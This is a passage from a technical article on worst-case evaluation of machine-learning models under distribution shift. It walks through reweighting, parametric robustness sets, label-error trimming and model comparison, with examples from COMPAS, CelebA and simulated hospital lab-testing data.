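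The robust models were trained for groups of at least 30 percent of the data, and all models were tested on groups from 1 to 100 percent. All the models had low average errors, but on the worst 5 percent or so of word pairs, the ordinary model predicted little better than chance. Training with whole-record weights cut that error by nearly half, and training with attribute weights reduced it further. This experiment comes close to worst-case evaluation because it measures fixed models' errors on their worst subgroups at many sizes. It also shows the value of repeated labels, which let an evaluator estimate conditional risk with a direct average instead of predicting it.

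The other task was to predict whether people convicted of a crime would offend again, using the COMPAS data. The researchers trained for groups making up at least 40 percent of the data, then split the test data by each of seven yes-or-no attributes. For each split, they recorded the higher of the two groups' error rates, averaged over 100 random divisions into training and test data.

| Test data split by | Ordinary training | Change with whole-record weights | Change with attribute weights |
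|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 37.7% | +5.8 | −1.1 |
| Young | 44.6% | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| Black | 37.7% | +5.2 | −1.4 |
| Hispanic | 37.5% | +7.4 | −2.1 |
| Other race | 37.9% | +6.6 | −2.6 |
| Female | 37.5% | +5.9 | −1.9 |
| Misdemeanor | 37.6% | +5.1 | −1.8 |

The changes are in percentage points. A second version of whole-record training did even worse, with increases of 4.0 to 10.9 points. Both results fit Hu and colleagues' finding that whole-record weights do not make classifiers robust. Attribute weights helped by only one to three points on six of the seven splits, and did not help on the split with the highest error rate. The table from Duchi and colleagues shows the largest reduction for "other race", a reduction of 1.1 points for "old" and a slight increase for "young", but they write that the largest reduction, 3 percent, was between young and old.

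### Why better training is only indirect evidence

A training experiment shows that minimizing a worst-case loss produced a better model for some group. Worst-case evaluation relies on a different claim, that a given model's worst-case loss predicts or limits its loss in a new population. Testing this claim requires computing the worst-case loss of fixed models on the original data and comparing it with their losses in the new population.

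In the digit experiment, the worst-case loss was useful for training but would have misled an evaluator choosing between the finished models. Suppose the evaluator had only handwritten digits and used whole-record weights with zero-one loss. As shown earlier, the worst-case loss then ranks models by their average error until it reaches 100 percent. Where the ordinary classifier had slightly lower error on handwritten digits, the evaluator would have preferred it, even though it was worse on typewritten ones.

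Worst-case training can also improve results on data its guarantee doesn't cover. Duchi and colleagues trained a model to predict quality ratings from the chemical properties of 1,500 red wines, then tested it on white wines. Training with attribute weights gave lower losses than ordinary training, both over all the white wines and in their worst subgroups. But white wines probably differ chemically from any mixture of the reds, so the worst-case loss on red wines doesn't guarantee an upper bound on the loss for white wines.

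Failures in training are equally indirect evidence about evaluation. Whole-record training increased error rates on the reoffending task, but the whole-record worst case of a fixed model is still a valid upper bound for every subgroup it covers.

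## When the worst case is too pessimistic or not pessimistic enough

If a hospital approves a model because its worst-case error rate is low, it assumes that its future patients will match one of the populations in the ambiguity set. Unrealistic populations in the set don't weaken this argument, because they can only raise the worst-case rate. If the hospital rejects the model because the rate is high, it assumes that the population with that rate could really occur and that the high rate is due to the model rather than faulty records.

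| Premise | Decision that relies on it | Objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future population is a permitted reweighting | Approving because the worst case is low | A new place may bring kinds of record, or relations between inputs and outcomes, that the test data lack | Let more variables shift, and add an allowance for new kinds of record |
| The damaging reweighting is plausible | Rejecting because the worst case is high | The worst weights may describe something no hospital would do | Restrict how each process may change |
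| High measured loss means that the model fails | Rejecting because the worst case is high | Wrong labels and freak records collect in the tail | Trim the tail, or recheck its records |

The same figure can therefore be too pessimistic for one decision and not pessimistic enough for the other.

### A shift that no hospital would produce

*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) simulates patients, half of whom have a disease. Doctors order a lab test for 73 percent of the sick patients and 27 percent of the healthy ones. The test result is a noisy number that is higher on average in sick patients. A model predicts the disease from whether a doctor ordered the test and, if so, the result.

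Since an order for the test is itself a sign of disease, the model classifies every untested patient as healthy and most tested patients as sick. It correctly classifies all the untested healthy patients and 93 percent of the tested sick ones, but only 31 percent of the tested healthy patients and none of the untested sick ones. Its overall accuracy is 75 percent.

Suppose the share of sick patients stays fixed and only test ordering may shift, with a cap of $1/\alpha$ on the weights. The worst-case weights are higher for healthy patients who were tested and sick patients who were not. For any $\alpha$ below 27 percent, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick patient, where the model's accuracy is about 16 percent. A subgroup size $\alpha$ of 20 percent therefore allows a policy that no doctor would follow, even though it may sound moderate.

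Larger sizes don't fully solve the problem. At $\alpha=50$ percent, the worst-case hospital tests 54 percent of its healthy patients and 46 percent of its sick ones. Healthy patients are more likely than sick ones to get the test at every size below about 54 percent.

### Limiting how a process may change

Thams and colleagues replace the cap with a parametric robustness set, in which a formula describes how a named process may change. In the example, the process is the ordering of tests. With $Y=1$ for sick patients and $Y=0$ for healthy ones, the shifted probability of a test is

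$$P_\delta(\text{test}\mid Y)=\sigma\bigl(\eta(Y)+\delta_0+\delta_1Y\bigr),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

Here $\eta(Y)$ is the logarithm of the odds of a test in the original data. The parameter $\delta_0$ raises or lowers these log-odds for everyone, and $\delta_1$ adds a further change for sick patients. When both are zero, the log-odds are unchanged. The evaluator sets limits on the two parameters and searches within those limits for the values that give the highest loss.

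Each choice of $\delta_0$ and $\delta_1$ still corresponds to a reweighting. A tested patient's weight is the new probability that such patients are tested divided by the old probability, and an untested patient's weight is the same ratio for the probability of not being tested.

Thams and colleagues suggest working in rounds, and they go through three with the simulated patients. In each round, the evaluator computes the worst case, shows clinicians the testing rates behind it, and tightens the limits if the clinicians find those rates unrealistic.

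| Permitted change in test ordering | Healthy patients tested | Sick patients tested | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 73% | 75% |
| Any | 100% | 0% | 16% |
| Any $\delta_0$, with $\delta_1$ between −1 and 1 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| $\delta_0$ only, with testing falling by at most 20 percentage points | 11% | 49% | 69% |

The limit on $\delta_1$ in the second round allows the odds of a test for sick patients, relative to healthy ones, to change by a factor of at most 2.7. Sick patients therefore remain more likely to get a test, and the worst case becomes a hospital that tests nobody. The third round allows only an overall rise or fall in testing.

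A cap with $\alpha$ at 80 percent also gives a worst-case accuracy of about 69 percent, but it describes a different hospital, which tests 34 percent of healthy patients and 66 percent of sick ones, so half of all patients still get a test. No choice of $\alpha$ can represent tests becoming scarcer for everyone.

The same approach works for several processes at once, such as the ages of patients and the ordering of tests. The original probabilities can follow any pattern if a variable is yes-or-no or has a few categories, but the evaluator has to assume a family of distributions for a continuous variable. If ages are normally distributed, for instance, the parameter could shift the average age.

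### Searching for the worst parameters

With many parameters, the worst combination is hard to find, because the loss can have several separate peaks. Large weights also make its estimates noisy. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss by a quadratic function of the parameters, which has a slope and a curvature that the evaluator can estimate from the original data. If only $\delta_0$ shifts, the approximation is

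$$E_\delta[\ell]\approx E[\ell]+\delta_0\,E\bigl[\mathrm{cov}(\ell,O\mid Y)\bigr]+\frac{\delta_0^2}{2}\,E\bigl[\mathrm{cov}\bigl(\ell,(O-p(Y))^2\mid Y\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $O$ is 1 for tested patients and 0 for the others, and $p(Y)$ is the original probability of a test. The slope depends on whether the model makes more errors on tested patients than on untested ones with the same disease status.

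In the example with zero-one loss, the slope is −0.024 and the curvature is 0.074. For the third round's worst case, with $\delta_0=-1.05$, the approximation gives an error rate of 31.8 percent, and the true rate is 31.2 percent. The approximation is much less accurate for large shifts: at $\delta_0=-3$, it gives 66 percent, but the true rate is 45 percent.

Thams and colleagues tested the method on synthetic images of faces. They trained an image generator on CelebA, which let them choose how common attributes such as baldness, glasses and lipstick were in each population. A classifier predicted gender from the images. Eight attributes could shift, seven of them at rates that depended on other attributes, which gave 31 parameters. They limited the size of the shift (the square root of the sum of the squared parameters) to 2 and repeated the search on 100 test sets of 1,000 images.

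The classifier's accuracy was 91.2 percent on the original population and averaged 87.4 percent under the shifts that the quadratic approximation found. One typical shift raised the share of bald people among older women from 4.7 to 10.9 percent and lowered the share of young women wearing lipstick from 92.4 to 86.8 percent. None of 400 random shifts of the same size reduced accuracy as much.

The researchers also searched for the worst parameters directly, using weighted averages of the loss. The approximation found a more damaging shift than the direct search in 96 of the 100 test sets. The table compares the two searches at three limits on the size of the shift.

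| Limit on the shift | Quadratic search: true accuracy | Quadratic estimate | Weighted estimate for the same shift | Weighted search: true accuracy | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 86.3% | 88.9% | 82.1% |
| 6 | 73.6% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 74.6% | 46.3% |
| 10 | 64.8% | 46.6% | 62.5% | 59.6% | 13.0% |

The weighted search badly exaggerated the damage because, like a search over many named groups, it tended to choose parameters whose estimated accuracy was low by chance. When the researchers used weighted averages only to evaluate the shifts that the quadratic search had found, the averages were accurate to within 2.3 points. But for limits above 6, the quadratic search no longer found the most damaging shifts.

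Because the images were artificial, the researchers could create each shifted population and measure the model's true accuracy on it. But the generator produced faces with given attributes in the same way before and after the shift. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when faces with the same attributes look different in photographs, for example because of a new camera.

### When the formula leaves out a real change

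Narrowing the ambiguity set makes the worst case more realistic only if the excluded changes don't happen. Thams and colleagues warn that if those changes do happen, the worst-case loss can be misleadingly low.

Suppose a hospital routinely tests half of its patients, whether or not they seem ill. Its overall testing rate is 50 percent, as in the original data, but the model's accuracy there is only 56 percent, well below the third round's supposed worst case of 69 percent. That round assumed that testing rates for sick and healthy patients move together. Routine screening is a realistic policy, and Subbaswamy and colleagues concluded that their sepsis model would do worse at hospitals that test widely. The second round's worst case, in which no patients are tested, could also occur at a small clinic without a laboratory.

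Working in rounds also makes it easy to stop when the result looks good. In the example, each round raised the worst-case accuracy, from 16 to 50 and then to 69 percent. An evaluator can guard against this by reporting every round's result and the reason for excluding each change. A hospital that does screen routinely would then see that the final figure does not apply to it.

### Faulty records in the tail

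A wrong label can make a correct prediction look like an error, and whole-record reweighting puts its weight on apparent errors. Suppose a model's true error rate is 5 percent and annotators mislabel a random 1 percent of the records. The measured average error is then 5.9 percent, 0.9 points too high, but the CVaR at $\alpha=10$ percent is 59 percent, 9 points too high.

Label errors distort the results of good models even more. If a model's true error rate is 0.5 percent, the same mislabeling raises the measured rate to 1.5 percent, and two thirds of the apparent errors are the annotators' mistakes.

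Attribute reweighting reduces the effect of random label errors by averaging over people with the same attributes. In the running example, random label errors would raise the measured error rate in G only from 20 to 20.6 percent. Averaging does not help if the label errors are concentrated in one group. If annotators had mislabeled 15 percent of G, a model with a true error rate of 5 percent in that group would appear to have an error rate of 18.5 percent. Wrong labels can also make the worst case too low, because a record counts as correct when the annotator and the model make the same mistake.

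In *DORO*, Zhai and colleagues showed how such records affect robust training. They trained networks on COMPAS, the reoffending data, with ordinary training and with two kinds of robust training, CVaR and a chi-square ball. The robust models were less accurate than the ordinary one, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. The researchers then repeatedly removed the 200 training records with the highest loss under an ordinary model, retraining that model each time, until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049 records. Robust training on the remaining data was stable and accurate. When the researchers flipped 20 percent of the remaining labels, ordinary training got only slightly worse, but robust training got much worse.

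The flipped labels show that label errors can cause the problem. The removal experiment is weaker evidence that the original data contained many faulty records. Reoffending is hard to predict, and even the best models in the study were wrong about roughly 30 percent of people. Many of the removed records are probably accurate descriptions of people who did something unexpected.

### Trimming before taking the worst case

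Zhai and colleagues' remedy is to discard the share $\varepsilon$ of records with the highest losses and compute the robust loss on the rest. For CVaR and a fixed model, this means sorting the $n$ losses, dropping the top $\varepsilon n$ and averaging the next $\alpha(1-\varepsilon)n$. In the running example, setting $\varepsilon$ to 1 percent and $\alpha$ to 10 percent removes ten errors. The worst tenth of the remaining records then contains 40 errors in 99 records, so the worst-case error rate falls from 50 to about 40 percent.

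If all ten discarded errors were real, the new figure is too low. If a model made only 5 errors on the 1,000 records, trimming would discard all of them, even if they were real, and the trimmed worst-case error would be zero at every $\alpha$.

The table shows Zhai and colleagues' results for worst-group accuracy. The figure before the arrow is for robust training, and the figure after it is for robust training with trimming. The third data set consists of online comments that models classify as toxic or not.

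| Data set | Ordinary training | CVaR | Chi-square ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% → 69.1% | 67.3% → 69.2% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% → 72.2% | 67.8% → 68.3% |
| Online comments | 64.6% | 63.9% → 68.0% | 65.6% → 67.2% |

Trimming raised worst-group accuracy in all six comparisons, but some gains were small. On COMPAS, the best trimmed model was only 0.4 points better than ordinary training, and on CelebA the gain for the chi-square ball was well within the margin of error. Zhai and colleagues write that trimming also consistently improved average accuracy, but their table shows that it fell from 83.9 to 82.2 percent for the chi-square ball on CelebA. They also used group labels to choose the final models, and an evaluator looking for unknown groups would not have those labels.

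The worst group's loss on clean data is provably at most the larger of two quantities, one of which is three times the trimmed CVaR. In the running example, this bound on the error rate is 121 percent, which is not useful to report because an error rate cannot exceed 100 percent.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) criticizes the training method on other grounds: the algorithm has no proof of convergence, and its rule for discarding records can fail even in the standard problem of estimating an average from contaminated data. During training, the losses that determine which records to discard change with the model. Evaluation uses a fixed model, so the convergence problem disappears, but the evaluator still has to decide whether the discarded records were faulty.

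Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, extend trimming to survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event such as death. A common loss there compares each patient with everyone still under observation at the time of that patient's event. A single faulty record can therefore change the losses of many others, and sorting individual losses no longer works. Kim and colleagues instead solve

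$$\min_{Q'}\;\max_{Q}\;\mathcal L(Q),$$

where $\mathcal L(Q)$ is the loss on the data reweighted to $Q$. The distribution $Q'$ must be a subgroup with a share of at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the observed data, and $Q$ must be a subgroup with a share of at least $\alpha$ of $Q'$. The minimization reduces the weight of suspicious records, and the maximization finds the worst subgroup of what remains. For ordinary losses, this gives the same result as Zhai and colleagues' trimmed CVaR.

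Their method was stable on contaminated simulated data, where robust training without trimming was not. On two survival benchmarks, it substantially improved performance in the worst group. As in Zhai and colleagues' work, the user has to choose $\varepsilon$ without knowing how many records are faulty.

### A rare group or bad data

CelebA shows how hard that choice is. Zhai and colleagues got their best worst-group accuracy by trimming 0.5 percent of the records, and they guessed that about that share of the data is faulty. The smallest group in their analysis is about 0.8 percent of the data. If that group's records had the highest losses, trimming 0.5 percent would remove more than 60 percent of the group the method is meant to protect.

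The 20 apparent errors in G could mean that the model often mispredicts this group or that annotators often mislabel it. Both explanations are consistent with the same inputs, labels and predictions, so no formula that uses only these, or losses computed from them, can distinguish the two.

An evaluator with a fixed model can check the labels. If the worst group has 1,000 records, specialists could relabel a random sample of 100 without seeing the model's predictions. With an error rate of about 20 percent, the sample would give the group's true error rate to within about 8 percentage points. The sample has to include records that the model seemed to get right. Rechecking only the apparent errors would make the estimate too low, because it would miss records on which the annotator and the model were both wrong.

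Relabeling helps little when the label is a recorded event, such as a death or an arrest. An unexpected event may be recorded correctly, and then averaging over people with similar attributes is better than discarding the record.

### New kinds of record

Reweighting gives no information about kinds of record that the test data lack, but the evaluator can bound their effect by estimating how common they will be. Suppose a share $b$ of the future population is of a kind absent from the test data, and the rest is a permitted reweighting with worst-case loss $V$. If no loss exceeds $B$, the average loss in the future population is at most

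$$(1-b)\,V+b\,B .$$

For an error rate, $B$ is 100 percent. If the worst-case error is 20 percent and 5 percent of future patients are of a new kind, the limit rises to 24 percent. If 30 percent are of a new kind, the limit rises to 44 percent, and the model needs testing on such patients before anyone can call it safe.

Groups can also be missing by chance. A random sample of 1,000 records has about a 5 percent chance of containing nobody from a group that makes up 0.3 percent of the population.

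Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that assumptions about the type and size of a shift are unavoidable, because no model can generalize to a population that has nothing in common with its training data. They divide evaluation methods by whether the evaluator has labeled records, unlabeled records or no records from the new population. Worst-case evaluation belongs to the last group. If unlabeled records are available, the evaluator can check whether they include kinds of input that the test data lack, which partly tests the first premise. But without labels, the evaluator cannot directly detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

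### Changed relations between inputs and outcomes

Attribute reweighting holds the conditional risk fixed, but a shift in an unrecorded variable can change it. Suppose a fifth of the patients in G have an unrecorded condition, and the model is wrong on 50 percent of those who have it and 12.5 percent of those who don't. Its error rate in G is then 20 percent. At the second clinic, where 60 percent of the patients in G have the condition, the rate is 35 percent. The model's error rates for patients with and without the condition are the same at both clinics, but an evaluator who sees only group membership would conclude that the risk in G has changed.

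If the evaluator recorded the condition and added it to $Z$, the difference would become a change of mix, but the ambiguity set might still exclude it. If G made up 55 percent of the second clinic's patients, patients in G with the condition would go from 2 to 33 percent of the population, which needs a weight of 16.5. An ambiguity set with $\alpha$ at 10 percent excludes this shift, and $\alpha$ would have to be about 6 percent or less to include it.

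*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) describes changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes as prevalent in tabular data, because of missing variables and hidden confounders (unrecorded causes that affect both inputs and outcomes). In image recognition, by contrast, people tend to label the same image the same way everywhere, so changes in the mix of images are more common. The paper studies how to adapt models to 7,650 shifts between places in three tabular data sets on income, mobility and public health coverage. The claim about prevalence is part of the paper's motivation and doesn't quantify how much of a typical drop in performance comes from each kind of change.

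That share can depend on how one calculates it. At the second clinic, the overall error rate rises from 5 to 20.8 percent because G's share rises from 10 to 55 percent and its error rate from 20 to 35 percent.

| Order of the calculation | Rise due to the mix | Rise due to the error rate in G |
|---|---|---|
| Change the mix first | 7.5 points | 8.3 points |
| Change the error rate first | 14.3 points | 1.5 points |

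Both calculations are correct. The higher error rate in G matters little when G is 10 percent of the patients and a lot when it is 55 percent. A report on the causes of a performance drop should therefore state which population it uses for the comparison. The remedy also depends on the cause, because collecting more records of a common kind may help with a change in the mix of patients but cannot supply a missing variable.

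Reweighting whole records covers both changes at the second clinic, so the first premise is more likely to hold. But it also covers populations that nobody expects, which makes it harder to argue that the worst population is plausible.

### Decisions that a pessimistic bound can support

Two models' worst-case losses may come from different populations, so comparing them doesn't show which model is better in any one place. An evaluator who has to choose between models A and B can instead look for the weights that are worst for A relative to B:

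$$\max_{w\in\mathcal W}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,(\ell_i^A-\ell_i^B).$$

If the result is zero or less, A is at least as good as B on every population in the ambiguity set, apart from sampling error. This holds even if some of those populations are unrealistic. Many label errors also cancel out, because a wrong label counts against both models if both predicted correctly.

One model has error rates of 20 percent in G and 3.3 percent elsewhere, and another has 6 percent in both groups. If only G's share may shift and $\alpha$ is 10 percent, the first model can be worse than the second by up to 14 percentage points, while the second can be worse by at most 2.7. A hospital that doesn't know its future patient mix has a good reason to choose the second model, even though that model's average error on the test data is a percentage point higher.

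When neither model is better under every shift, implausible shifts can determine which one is chosen. Thams and colleagues compared a model that uses age, test orders and test results with one that uses only age. Changes in test ordering don't affect the age-only model, so it looks better if arbitrary changes are allowed. For moderate changes in the testing rate, the full model had the lower worst-case loss. Choosing by the worst case over all possible changes would have meant giving up useful test results to guard against testing policies that no hospital follows.

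For approval, a pessimistic bound is most convincing when the model passes anyway. If the true average error is 0.1 percent, the whole-record worst case at $\alpha=10$ percent is 1 percent. A hospital that accepts a 1 percent error doesn't need to discuss which of the shifts covered by the bound are realistic. It still has to consider new kinds of patient, and whether the loss measures what matters. Thams and colleagues point out that a model may depend on race in an ethically unacceptable way even if its worst-case error is low.

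A high bound is a good reason to withhold approval until someone has checked the population and the records that produced it. The reviewer can ask the developer for data from a hospital with similar testing rates, or approve the model only for hospitals whose rates stay within a safe range. If nobody can rule out encountering that population and errors would cause serious harm, rejecting the model may be reasonable, but only if current practice would do better with those patients.
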